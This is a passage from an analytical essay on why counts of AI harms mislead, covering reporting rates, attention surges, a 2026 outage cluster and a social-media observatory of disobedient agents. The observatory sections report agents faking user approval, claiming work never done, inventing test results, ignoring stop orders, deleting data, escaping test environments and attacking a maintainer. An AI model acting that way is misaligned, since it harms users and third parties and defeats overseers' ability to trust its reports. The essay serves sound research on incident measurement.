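Some of these gaps would close if the people harmed could report directly, as organisations often do. Four of the five newest reports on the AIID's front page in mid-November were notices from organisations involved in the incident or speaking for a victim. The research group Epoch AI described how AI agents had tried to exploit its website. A Slovenian medical association warned that an altered video showed one of its surgeons endorsing a fake remedy. The Japanese city of Toyooka announced that a self-driving bus had hit a stone wall, and a New York medical school told patients that researchers had used their data without authorisation.

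Private individuals rarely have a website that AIID contributors read. AI developers do, but they seldom use it to report incidents. In 2023 the AIID's editors began tagging official responses from the companies responsible. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 tagged reports and found that only five were official statements a developer or deployer had volunteered. Most of the others were reactions from other people, or comments that a journalist or regulator had requested. The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI require some companies to notify the authorities of serious incidents, but according to Mengesha and colleagues neither law requires anyone to publish the notifications.

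A complaint to a public body doesn't depend on a journalist covering the harm, but the victim has to know that something went wrong, know where to complain and think it worth the effort. For consumer fraud, Keith Anderson (2021) found in the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) paper *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* that only 4.8% of victims, about one in 21, had complained to a government body or to a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles disputes with companies.

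Reporting of drug side effects is also very incomplete, even though health services have run reporting schemes that doctors can use for decades. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reports with a fuller record of side effects. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. At the two ends of that range, a hundred reports would represent about 560 side effects and 5,000. A correction factor from one drug scheme could therefore be wrong by a factor of nine in another, and applying one to AI would be even harder to justify.

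Serious side effects are also more likely to be reported. In some of the studies of general practice that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, 95% of all side effects went unreported, compared with 80% of serious ones, so a serious side effect was about four times as likely to be reported as the average one. In such a system, the number of reports would rise if side effects became more serious without becoming more common.

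People probably report a smaller share of AI harms than of frauds or drug reactions. Fraud victims usually find out that their money has gone, and a doctor knows which drug the patient took. Someone who loses money to a caller with a cloned voice may never learn that software produced the voice, so the complaint will appear in the fraud statistics with no mention of AI. Someone becoming dependent on a chatbot may regard it as a friend and see nothing to report. A notorious product could be an exception if its users have all heard that they can complain about it.

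The available counts are small. Haskins (2025), in the WIRED article *People Who Say They're Experiencing AI Psychosis Beg the FTC for Help*, reported that the FTC had received 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT between November 2022 and August 2025. In several of them, people blamed ChatGPT for delusions or paranoia. Multiplying 200 by 21 to get 4,200 people would be meaningless, because the multiplier applies to fraud and many of the complaints concern ordinary matters such as subscriptions.

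A complaint also records what the complainant believes. Nobody has necessarily checked whether the event happened or whether AI caused it, as a newspaper might have done before publishing. Complaints can warn early of a new kind of harm because they don't depend on a journalist reporting it first. But someone would have to investigate the complaints before they could be used to estimate a minimum number of victims.

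### Whether a stable bias cancels out

Defenders of incident counts can reply that the counts show a trend as long as the reporting rate is stable. Mengesha and colleagues make this argument but require the method of measurement to stay fixed, which is a stricter condition than it sounds.

Even if the reporting rate for each kind of harm stays constant, the total number of reports can be a misleading measure of harm when the mix of harms changes, as in this invented example with two kinds of harm.

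| | Share reported | Harms, year 1 | Entries, year 1 | Harms, year 2 | Entries, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Dependence on chatbots | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 | 50,000 | 50 |
| Total | | 101,000 | 200 | 52,000 | 250 |

The number of entries rises by a quarter while the number of harms falls by almost half. The trend in each row is correct but the total is misleading, so a cautious analyst would track each kind of harm separately and put little weight on the total. This matters for the AIID because Booth's figures show malicious use growing much faster than other kinds of incident.

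The reporting rate also has to stay steady when the people who do the work change. Atherton publishes a roundup of new entries every three months, and readers can tell from the serial numbers how many there were.

| Period | Serial numbers | New entries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | Atherton |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | Atherton |
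| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | Atherton |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | Atherton |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 | AI Incident Database |

The last period is about two weeks longer than the others, so its 210 entries correspond to roughly 180 in three months. Harm may have been steady until spring 2026 and then increased. But the figures would look the same if a few people could process only about a hundred incidents a quarter and then found more time, more help or better methods. When editors are working at full capacity, a rise in harm leaves the count unchanged and lowers the reporting rate, so the bias changes when harm does.

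Atherton's batch for May to July includes the Kosovo search and other work on older reporting, so more searching explains at least part of the rise. Of the 148 new entries, at least 37 concern incidents from 2025 and at least ten concern earlier ones. Stanford HAI had reported a total of 362 incidents for 2025, so three months of work in 2026 raised that total by about a tenth.

Contributors add some incidents late and have had less time to find those from the most recent year, so that year's total is less complete than earlier ones, and comparing them understates growth. More intensive searching has the opposite effect, because contributors then catch a larger share of recent incidents soon after they happen. Readers cannot tell from the published totals which effect is larger.

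New tools can also make counts from different years harder to compare. A contributor who uses a language model to search and translate the foreign press will find incidents they would have missed a few years ago. Progress in AI can therefore raise the number of recorded AI incidents without causing the additional incidents.

Funding similarly affects the count. In its appeal for donations, the AI Incident Database (AIID) promises that support will improve "incident coverage", meaning a higher reporting rate. The count should therefore rise after a large grant and fall after the loss of one. Better coverage makes the AIID a more useful archive, as the Kosovo search did by preserving incidents that the international press had ignored, but it also makes yearly totals harder to compare.

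Researchers could partly correct the counts, because the AIID's public data include the news site that published each report, the date it was submitted and, unless the submitter chose to be anonymous, the submitter's name. They could count only incidents that came from a fixed list of news sites, reached the AIID within 90 days and had a submitter who was active in both years. This series would be much smaller, but Balkan searches and old cases would no longer inflate it. It would still depend on how much time those submitters had, and would still rise whenever the listed sites published more stories about harm from AI.

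## How surges of attention change the number of reports

Public interest in a subject and news coverage of it can multiply within days. An attention shock is an event on a known date that sets off such a rise. Reports then increase whether or not harm does, and the effects on the count can last for years.

### The attention cycle and the media storm

The economist Anthony Downs argued in his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology* that public attention to a domestic problem tends to pass through five stages. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which tested the idea on American policy areas, lists them:

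1. The pre-problem stage, when the problem exists but the public pays it little attention.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, when some event alerts the public and people expect a quick solution.
3. Realising the cost of significant progress.
4. Gradual decline of public interest.
5. The post-problem stage, when attention stays low apart from occasional revivals.

Downs thought conditions were usually worse in the pre-problem stage than when the public became interested. If so, a count of reports would be lowest when harm was highest. He also expected the agencies and programmes founded during the excitement to outlast it. The 1985 study found that organisational activity peaked with public concern or just after it. An office opened in such a period to take complaints about AI would keep collecting them afterwards, so the count might never fall back to its old level.

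Political scientists call surges of news coverage media storms, which UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* describes as sudden, high-volume coverage that lasts at least a week. Amber Boydstun and her colleagues paired 43 storms with 43 similar events that did not become storms. In every storm, the event was very newsworthy, the public was already primed to care about the issue, the news had room for the story, and politicians, celebrities or social media spread it. Each of the other events lacked at least one of these conditions. The ratings were subjective, and the raters presumably knew which events had become storms, so the real pattern is probably less consistent.

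The number of victims does not explain which events become media storms. In June 2023, a boat carrying migrants sank off Greece and hundreds of people died. Four days later, the Titan submersible was lost with five people aboard, and only the Titan became a media storm in the American press.

Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2023), in *When it Rains, it Pours*, found that the typical media storm peaks within a few days and then fades over two weeks or more. They also review explanations of how storms grow, one of which is that editors become more willing to run similar stories. This is plausible because readers now know the subject, a reporter is already working on it and rival papers are covering it, so an editor may run a minor case that they would have turned down a month earlier.

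The *New York Times* published just over 100 articles a year about killings by the American police in the decade before 2014. It published 705 in 2014, when an officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. Coverage returned to its old level within a few years, then reached 1,525 articles in 2020, after the murder of George Floyd. Estimates of the number of people killed by police since 2010 range from about 1,300 to 2,100 a year. The number of articles therefore changed by a factor of about 15, while the number of deaths changed by a factor of 1.6 at most. Someone who used the number of articles to measure killings would have concluded that they rose sharply in 2014, fell back within a few years and rose even higher in 2020.

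### What a surge does to a count

Publicity helps people recognise harm. A family whose son spent months confiding in a chatbot may not connect it with his breakdown until they read about a similar case. They also learn that journalists and lawyers are interested, and that they are not alone. More people then attribute harms to AI and disclose them, which raises the reporting rate.

When attention to a harm surges, some of the cases people report are old. In early 2002 the *Boston Globe* published an investigation into sexual abuse by Catholic priests, which drew wide attention. Boydstun found that 32% of the survivors of such abuse over about four decades came forward in 2002, although fewer than 0.5% of the alleged assaults took place that year. The 0.5% is likely to be too low, because some victims of assaults in 2002 had probably not yet spoken up, but it would have to be 64 times as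 high to match the share who came forward. A chart of reports by year would therefore show a spike in 2002 that did not reflect a rise in assaults.

Later, the harms become familiar and less newsworthy, and editors have other subjects to cover. The OECD found that some themes come and go in AI coverage, as one would expect.

The invented figures below put the three effects together.

| Invented example | Month before the surge | Month of the surge | Same month, two years later |
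|---|---|---|---|
| New harms | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share reported promptly | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Reports of new harms | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Reports of old harms | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Total reports | 25 | 70 | 25 |

During the surge the count almost triples while harm stays the same. Of the 45 extra reports, 20 come from better recognition and 25 from old cases. Two years later harm has doubled, but the count is back to its level before the surge because each harm is only half as likely to be reported as it was then. Comparing the last two columns would suggest that harm had fallen by almost two thirds.

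### Drug scares and shark attacks

One of the largest effects of publicity on any count occurred in reports of drug side effects. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid-hormone tablet that tens of thousands of New Zealanders took, changed its inactive ingredients. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2009) report in the BMJ article *Thyroxine* that doctors and patients sent in 14 reports of side effects in the 30 years before the change and more than 1,400 in the 18 months after it, about 2,000 times as many a year. A follow-up study found that reports rose after television bulletins about the tablets, most clearly for the symptoms the bulletins had named. Some of the reported symptoms were surely real, since a new formulation can affect how the body absorbs a drug, and worry can produce symptoms by itself. But the active ingredient was the same, so it is hard to believe that the new tablets were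 2,000 times as harmful as the old ones.

Official warnings often don't increase the number of reports. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) compared the number of reports on 100 drugs in the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) side-effect database before and after the agency issued a safety alert. It then made the same comparison for sham alerts, which the FDA had never issued. In the short term, reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones. Over a longer period, which covered 91 of the drugs, they rose by at least that much after 24 real alerts and 28 sham ones. Reports did jump for a few drugs, but the sham alerts suggest that many of the rises after real alerts would have happened anyway.

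The two findings are compatible because the New Zealand scare reached patients through newspapers and television for months, while many FDA alerts get little notice outside the medical profession. Not every burst of publicity inflates a count, so applying a standard discount would be a mistake. The size of the effect has to be estimated from data on the particular burst.

Shark attacks in 2001 are the best-known case of media coverage rising without a rise in the events covered. In July a shark bit off the arm of an eight-year-old boy in Florida, and American newspapers and television reported one attack after another for the next two months. *Time* put the "Summer of the Shark" on its cover. The International Shark Attack File, a register whose staff investigate each case, recorded 76 unprovoked attacks worldwide in 2001, down from 85 in 2000, and deaths fell from 12 to 5.

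The publicity should, if anything, have led people to report more bites to the register, so a drop in reporting probably doesn't explain the lower number. The figures show that the summer's coverage was no guide to the number of attacks, though they don't prove that the sea had become safer, because frightened bathers may have stayed on the beach. The coverage ended abruptly on 11 September, when the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington took over the news.

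### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, among others. The FAA's failure caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected a common cause involving AI. The Week ran an article titled *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), and Senator Mark Warner blamed organisations rushing to patch software flaws found by AI tools. The Associated Press reported that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them (*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026).

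*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collects what companies and reporters had disclosed about the causes of nine of the outages. The FAA's outage probably began with a new router in Arkansas, Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Only the NSA's outage was explicitly linked to patching security flaws. Patching may have contributed to others. Hochstein found no details about several of the nine, including those at United Airlines and the hotel chain Marriott, and he mentions reports that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress that patching caused the outages more generally. But a database that added nine AI incidents for the week would have had documented grounds for at most one, and even in that one AI's role would have been indirect.

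Downdetector, a website where people report that an app or service isn't working, has figures that distinguish the number of complaints from the number of outages. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) describes a week in which the site received 6.4 million reports from the United States, four times as many as usual. Microsoft's outage alone produced nearly 3.9 million of them. Downdetector calls an outage large if one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. There were four large outages that week, compared with an average of a little more than one, but the total for the previous 30 days was ordinary because October had been quiet. Excluding the pandemic years, outages in the site's American and British data have become rarer since about 2022.

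Four in a week sounds like too many for chance. If large outages happen independently at an average rate of 1.1 a week, however, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of four or more is

1 − e^(−1.1) × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1²/2 + 1.1³/6) ≈ 0.026

Multiplied by 52 weeks, that gives between one and two such weeks a year. Downdetector had at least three in the past year, including Christmas week and a week in June, which each had more than four. Large outages may cluster slightly more than chance would predict, but a common cause isn't needed to explain this cluster. Attention also affects Downdetector's counts, because nervous users are quicker to check the site and complain, which can push a medium-sized outage over the threshold.

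Newsrooms seem to have lowered their threshold for reporting outages. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, points out that a Microsoft outage in September lasted longer but got much less mainstream attention. Drawing on his experience as a reporter, he says that one big failure leaves people on edge, so the next minor one becomes news. Sign-in trouble at Marriott was one such minor failure in November, and the trade-press headline placed it amid a "flurry" of outages. By 25 November, when Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani updated the Associated Press article, its opening list of disruptions had grown to include a different kind of event, a cyberattack on the CIA.

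### The September shock

The outages were themselves harmful events, but in September attention to AI risk had surged without any new harm to set it off. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* dates the post to Tuesday 8 September, while *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates it to the following day. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had more than 110 million views.

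*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's warning with two earlier resignation posts that had similar messages. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew roughly one million. Coxon's drew 18 times as many views as Leike's and about 110 times as many as Sharma's. Lichtenberg gives two explanations. The public had turned against data centres in the meantime, and beliefs can spread through what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Such a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the surge is not evidence for or against Coxon's warning.

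One incident count, the AIM, includes the resignation itself, under the title *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). The software labelled the entry a hazard, with the explanation that no harm had yet occurred. Filtering out hazards removes this entry, but it doesn't correct for a journalist who reports on a misbehaving AI agent in October but would have considered the story too technical in August.

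It is harder to find out how many such stories there were, because the September shock was not the only change. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, and users' posts about AI failures had already risen in July. The AIID had also begun adding entries faster before Coxon's post, so we can't tell from its growth since then how much the shock contributed.

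### Sorting reports by the date of the harm

Reports of harms that occurred before the shock can separate some of these explanations. Publicity in September cannot cause a harm in June, so if reports of June harms suddenly increase after the publicity, the increase must come from reporting.

To run the test, a researcher would record when each distinct harm happened and when someone first published a report of it. A first report published within, say, 14 days of the harm would count as prompt, and one published more than 60 days after it would count as late. The researcher would then count the prompt and late reports in equal periods before and after the shock. An invented result might look like this.

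| Invented example | Eight weeks before the shock | Eight weeks after | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt reports (harm up to 14 days old) | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Late reports (harm more than 60 days old) | 10 | 30 | 3 |

With a cut-off of 60 days and a window of eight weeks (56 days), every late report in the second column concerns a harm from before the shock. The number of late reports tripled, which shows that attention affects reporting. Prompt reports grew by half. If attention had also tripled the reporting rate for new harms, the number of new harms would have halved (1.5 / 3 = 0.5). That assumption is risky because old cases pile up for years and a surge can release many of them at once. New harms have no such backlog, so the tripling probably overstates how much attention inflates prompt reports.

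Other results would mean other things.

| Late reports | Prompt reports | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | Reporting has increased, and harm may have increased as well |
| Rise | No change | Publicity is bringing out old cases, with no sign of more new harm |
| No change | Rise | Harm has increased, or publicity helps only fresh stories |
| No change | No change | The shock had no visible effect on the count |

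An increase only in reports made soon after the harm would be the best evidence that harm is growing, but it would not be conclusive in a count based on news. Editors prefer recent events, so during a surge of attention they may publish more new cases while still rejecting old ones. Complaints and lawsuits would be a better test because people can file them long after the harm.

The researcher would also need a baseline, because the stock of old, unreported harms grows with AI use, and late reports should rise slowly even in a quiet year. As with the sham alerts in the FDA study, the researcher could repeat the calculation around dates with no surge of attention to see how large a rise appears by chance. Comparing kinds of harm would also help. Coxon's post was about losing control of AI, so it should have raised late reports of agents escaping from tests more than late reports of romance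 scams. If both rose equally, something else was probably responsible, such as an editor having more time.

Continuing the count for a year or two would test whether harms lose their news value as they become familiar. If prompt reports fell below their pre-shock level while records from outside the news, such as insurance claims, held steady or rose, the decline would reflect less reporting rather than less harm.

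The main practical difficulty is dating the harm. A growing dependence on a chatbot has no clear date, unlike a wrongful arrest, so the test leaves out many of the slow harms that publicity may do most to reveal. The date a database added an entry can't be used as the report date, because editors add some cases years late. The AIM's dates are also unsuitable by themselves, since they follow the news. The AIID is a better starting point because its editors date each incident and keep the articles' publication dates.

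Nobody appears to have published this test for AI incidents. The closest thing to it is Atherton's batch for May to July 2026, which includes many older cases. But that batch closed more than a month before Coxon's post, and many of the older cases came from the editor's own searches.

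## Counting AI failures from users' posts on X

The Loss of Control Observatory counts posts on X in which users share screenshots of an AI agent doing something they had forbidden. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks such as editing files or sending emails. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The count depends on what users notice and choose to post, rather than on journalists or database editors. It also depends on how well software can tell a deceptive system from a faulty one.

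Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the method and its results for 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 in *Scheming in the wild*. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the user or developer intended. But they count an incident if there is evidence of either covertness or unintended goals, so an agent that openly ignores an order to stop also qualifies. In other cases, agents faked their user's approval, reported work they had never done or invented test results.

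### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The software searches X for posts that name an AI product, contain a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat.

| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts kept by screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
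| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

A cheap language model screens the posts, with instructions to keep borderline ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then reads each remaining post and its images and scores the evidence from 0 to 9. Its instructions are much stricter. It should give 0 to a post without a transcript, mark down jokes, advertisements and behaviour the user deliberately provoked, and treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors.

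The last step merges posts about the same event. Without it, a single incident, in which an agent deleted a user's emails, would make up an eighth of the count (112 of 895 posts).

Merging posts also causes some errors. Shaffer Shane and colleagues split one group of five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents. They describe two of the five as later reports of events already in the group, and another as a round-up of failures by several products. One of the events, the deletion of a company's database, seems to be the one that *Fortune* reported in July 2025, three months before the collection period began.

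The software can also make the opposite error, counting separate incidents as one, and this becomes more likely as posts multiply. It can merge two groups of posts if they name the same product and the same kind of action, fall within 60 days of each other and use somewhat similar words. It can therefore count two strangers' reports of agents deleting data in the same month as one incident. The researchers found six such cases in one group and separated them, but they reviewed only groups of three or more posts. These mistakes are small compared with the rise from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last.

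### Most incidents barely pass

Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, the lowest passing score. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. A score of 5 means that scheming or something like it is a better explanation than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the post is not fully credible. According to the model's instructions, the scores that should reliably indicate trends over time are 7 to 9. Only 30 incidents scored that high, about six a month, so the researchers based their main trend on all 698.

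The scores rate the evidence for an incident, not the harm it caused. Most incidents did little harm, or harm that users could undo. Among the exceptions, a coding agent deleted a system holding two and a half years of students' work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that even in the more serious cases, the agent may simply have misunderstood its instructions.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of nine language models. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus. A consensus of two people is less erratic than either of them alone, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model is more accurate than a person. The researchers chose Claude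 because it did best on these 52 posts, so its result is a little better than it would be on new ones.

A bigger problem is that this kappa barely penalizes small disagreements. It weights each one by the square of its size, so on a scale from 0 to 9 a one-point difference has a weight of (1/9)² ≈ 0.012, compared with 1 for a nine-point difference. When a model gives a 5 where people would give a 4, the kappa hardly falls, but a false incident is added to the count.

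### A small error rate and a large pile of posts

The model accepted only about one in 205 of the screened posts, so small sorting errors could distort this count even more than the AIM's. A hypothetical false-positive rate of 0.2% would produce about 365 false cases among the screened posts, or 41% of the 895 accepted. The false share of the 698 distinct incidents could be higher still, because merging combines a viral event's 112 posts into one incident but leaves most isolated mistakes as separate incidents.

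Nobody knows how often the model wrongly accepts negative posts, and 52 posts are far too few to estimate it. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2% would require the model to correctly reject all of about 1,500 posts that people had judged to be negative.

The growth in the count is harder to attribute to false positives. In the first month, incidents amounted to 0.21% of the screened posts, so a constant false-positive rate could not have been much higher than that. The table below applies several hypothetical rates to the 31,159 posts screened in the first month and the 53,449 screened in the last, counting each false positive as a separate incident.

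| Hypothetical false-positive rate | False cases, first month | False cases, last month | Genuine incidents, first month | Genuine incidents, last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 65 | 319 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 53 | 34 | 266 |
| 0.2% | 62 | 107 | 3 | 212 |
| 0.1%, rising to 0.4% | 31 | 214 | 34 | 105 |

If the error rate is constant, the count overstates the number of incidents but understates their growth. At a rate of 0.1%, genuine incidents grew by a factor of 7.8 rather than 4.9. Only a rising error rate would exaggerate the growth, as in the last row, where the true factor is 3.1. The rate could rise if more programmers began posting logs of ordinary bugs that resemble disobedience. The simplest check would be to have people score all 895 accepted posts without seeing their dates or the model's scores.

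### Comparing incidents with other talk about AI

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the growth in incidents with the growth in two larger sets of posts from X over the same months, to address the objection that people there had merely begun to complain more.

| Measure | First month | Last month | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 |
| Posts kept by screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 |
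| Distinct incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 |

If users had only become more talkative or more hostile to AI, all three numbers should have grown by about the same factor. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves growth by a factor of about 2.9 that the increase in screened posts cannot explain.

The researchers also fitted a regression to the daily counts. With time as the only predictor, the counts grew by about 47% a month. After they adjusted for the daily numbers of screened posts and negative posts, the estimate fell to 0.8% a day, or about 27% a month. More talk about AI therefore explains part of the rise, but not most of it. The remaining trend is statistically significant, though a significance test cannot identify its cause.

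The Observatory's comparison posts come from people complaining about AI on the same site, so a change in X's user base or in the general mood should affect them too. That makes this method better than a raw count, and its comparison closer than the OECD's share of AI news.

The comparison posts are still a poor measure of how many people use agents. More than 99% of the screened posts failed the scoring, and many of those are about something other than an agent disobeying its user. If the number of people using coding agents had grown fivefold while complaints about chatbots held steady, incidents could have risen by a factor of 4.9 and screened posts by much less. Several widely used agents and agentic models came out during the five months, including the open-source agent OpenClaw in November.

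Wider use of agents may also have improved the evidence users can post. Many agents keep a written log of each action, so a user can post a screenshot showing both the instruction and the violation. Users can't show as compactly that a chatbot misled them over several weeks. A shift from chatbots to agents could therefore raise the share of failures that score at least 5, even if failures became no more frequent.

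In this invented example, four different histories produce the same growth in incidents.

| What changed (invented) | Tasks given to agents | Failures per task | Share of failures posted with good evidence | Incidents counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | × 1 | × 4.9 | × 1 | × 4.9 |
| Use | × 4.9 | × 1 | × 1 | × 4.9 |
| Evidence | × 1 | × 1 | × 4.9 | × 4.9 |
| All three | × 2.5 | × 0.8 | × 2.45 | × 4.9 |

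In the last row, agents fail less often per task while the count rises almost fivefold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies as possible causes, and concede that they cannot separate them. They also acknowledge that their method cannot reliably track how those tendencies change, but some of the newspaper headlines that followed were less careful.

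### A fall, then a record

The Centre published newer figures on 28 August 2026. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on them, gives 158 incidents for June, 306 for July and a running total of 1,664 by 9 August. Converting these figures to daily rates allows comparison with the earlier results.

| Period | Incidents a day |
|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 2.0 |
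| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 10.0 |
| Earlier peak, March 2026 | 10.5 |
| June 2026 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 11.3 |

The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) is accurate about June and July, but the rise followed a fall of about half since March. People's use of agents is unlikely to have halved in those months. More likely, agents behaved better for a while, users lost interest in posting about them, or the collection of posts changed, since it depends on the access X allows. Any of these changes could have reversed in July.

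The record itself is weak evidence of anything new. The Observatory recorded 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with the 315 expected at March's rate. If incidents occur independently, the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about √(315 + 338) ≈ 26, so chance could easily explain a gap of 23. On the same assumption, the rise of 148 from June to July is too large to attribute to chance, because the corresponding standard deviation is about 22.

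Publicity may explain part of that rise, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures that summer were drawing attention at about the same time. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published on 6 August, analyses three recent incidents involving the two companies' models, and CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, covered the disclosures in its August brief. Heavy coverage of disobedient agents gives users a reason to look through their own agents' logs and a larger audience for what they find. The comparison with general complaints about AI would not detect most of this effect, because the publicity concerned exactly the behaviour the Observatory counts.

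A second article in The News International, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), reports that researchers found a growing proportion of cases showed more severe deception and conflict with users' intentions. This is some evidence against a surge of attention as the explanation for the rise in cases. Such a surge should bring in many trivial cases and lower that proportion, unless the publicity leads people to post mainly about deception.

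The OECD's AIM also has an entry based on news coverage of the Observatory's figures, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), which it labelled an incident. The model's explanation mentions injury to people, although most of the Observatory's cases did no significant harm. The AIM appears to have done the same with the Centre's earlier results in a March entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). Citing the AIM and the Observatory as independent evidence of a rise therefore partly counts the same posts twice.

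### Data that would separate the explanations

The Centre's software already records which AI model each post concerns, so the researchers could follow a single version for several months after its release. If the developer left that version unchanged, a rise in incidents would have to come from more use, different tasks and tools, or more posting. A jump when users moved to a new version would more strongly suggest a change in the model's behaviour, although new versions also attract publicity.

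For a closer comparison group, the researchers could also count posts in which people complain that their coding agent is slow, expensive or prone to crashing. These posts come from the same users as the incidents and should increase as agents spread, but they have nothing to do with deception.

The most informative data would come from a random sample of agents' logs, scored by the same rules every month whether or not anyone had posted about them. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in those scores.

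| Explanation | Failures per million tasks in sampled logs | Ordinary complaints about agents | Share of failures that users post with good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents behave worse | Rises | No change | No change |
| More people use agents | No change | Rises | No change |
| Users document failures better | No change | No change | Rises |

Only the companies that run the agents have such logs on a large scale. They also know of many failures that never reach X. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

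### What the posts are good for

The Observatory is most convincing as proof that a behaviour occurs in real use. Critics often object that laboratory experiments on deceptive AI use artificial situations and push the model into misbehaving. A transcript from someone's ordinary work avoids that objection if it is genuine. Links to shared chats are better evidence of authenticity than screenshots, which users can easily edit.

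The only incident that scored 8 shows how outside evidence can strengthen a post. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not explicitly called for such an attack. This case would prove that such behaviour occurs even if every post that scored 5 were mistaken.

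Other researchers have found similar behaviour with stricter methods. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue limited to cases where agents clearly and knowingly acted against their users' intentions, has 44 entries, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception. The research organisation Transluce looks for traces that agents leave on the public internet, so its findings don't depend on users choosing to post. Its *Incident Investigations* includes an October 2026 report on agents that tried to get around websites' restrictions during benchmark tests.

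The Observatory also finds failures that newspapers would ignore. In July alone, it recorded more than twice as many incidents as the AIID added from May through July, even though the AIID covers all kinds of harm. One agent reportedly removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to get its user a place. Most editors would consider that too minor to cover, but it is an early example of an agent harming a third party to please its user. Safety researchers would want to know about it before agents control more important systems.

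People who post about AI on X are disproportionately technology professionals, so counts of their posts overrepresent failures of coding agents relative to failures of systems used in hospitals, schools or welfare offices. Some coding failures are also missed, because many programmers cannot share transcripts of confidential work for their employers. A ranking of AI companies by number of incidents would partly reflect how popular each company's products are with programmers who post on X.

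The method's other advantage is speed. The software could flag a post within minutes, while the EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident. The Centre would have to publish more often for the public to benefit, since its July figures came out four weeks after the month ended. The count can serve as an early alarm even if it does not explain why incidents rose from 158 to 306. An investigator could start by reading the July posts and asking the users who wrote them for the full logs.

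## Views, shares and other platform metrics

The Loss of Control Observatory counts each incident once, however many people saw the posts about it. Claims about deepfakes and AI-generated misinformation are more often based on audience size, as measured by engagement, meaning the views, likes, shares and comments that a platform records.

### From content to harm

Content usually has to pass through several steps before it harms someone who sees it, and most metrics record only one of them.

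| Step | What happens | What records it |
|---|---|---|
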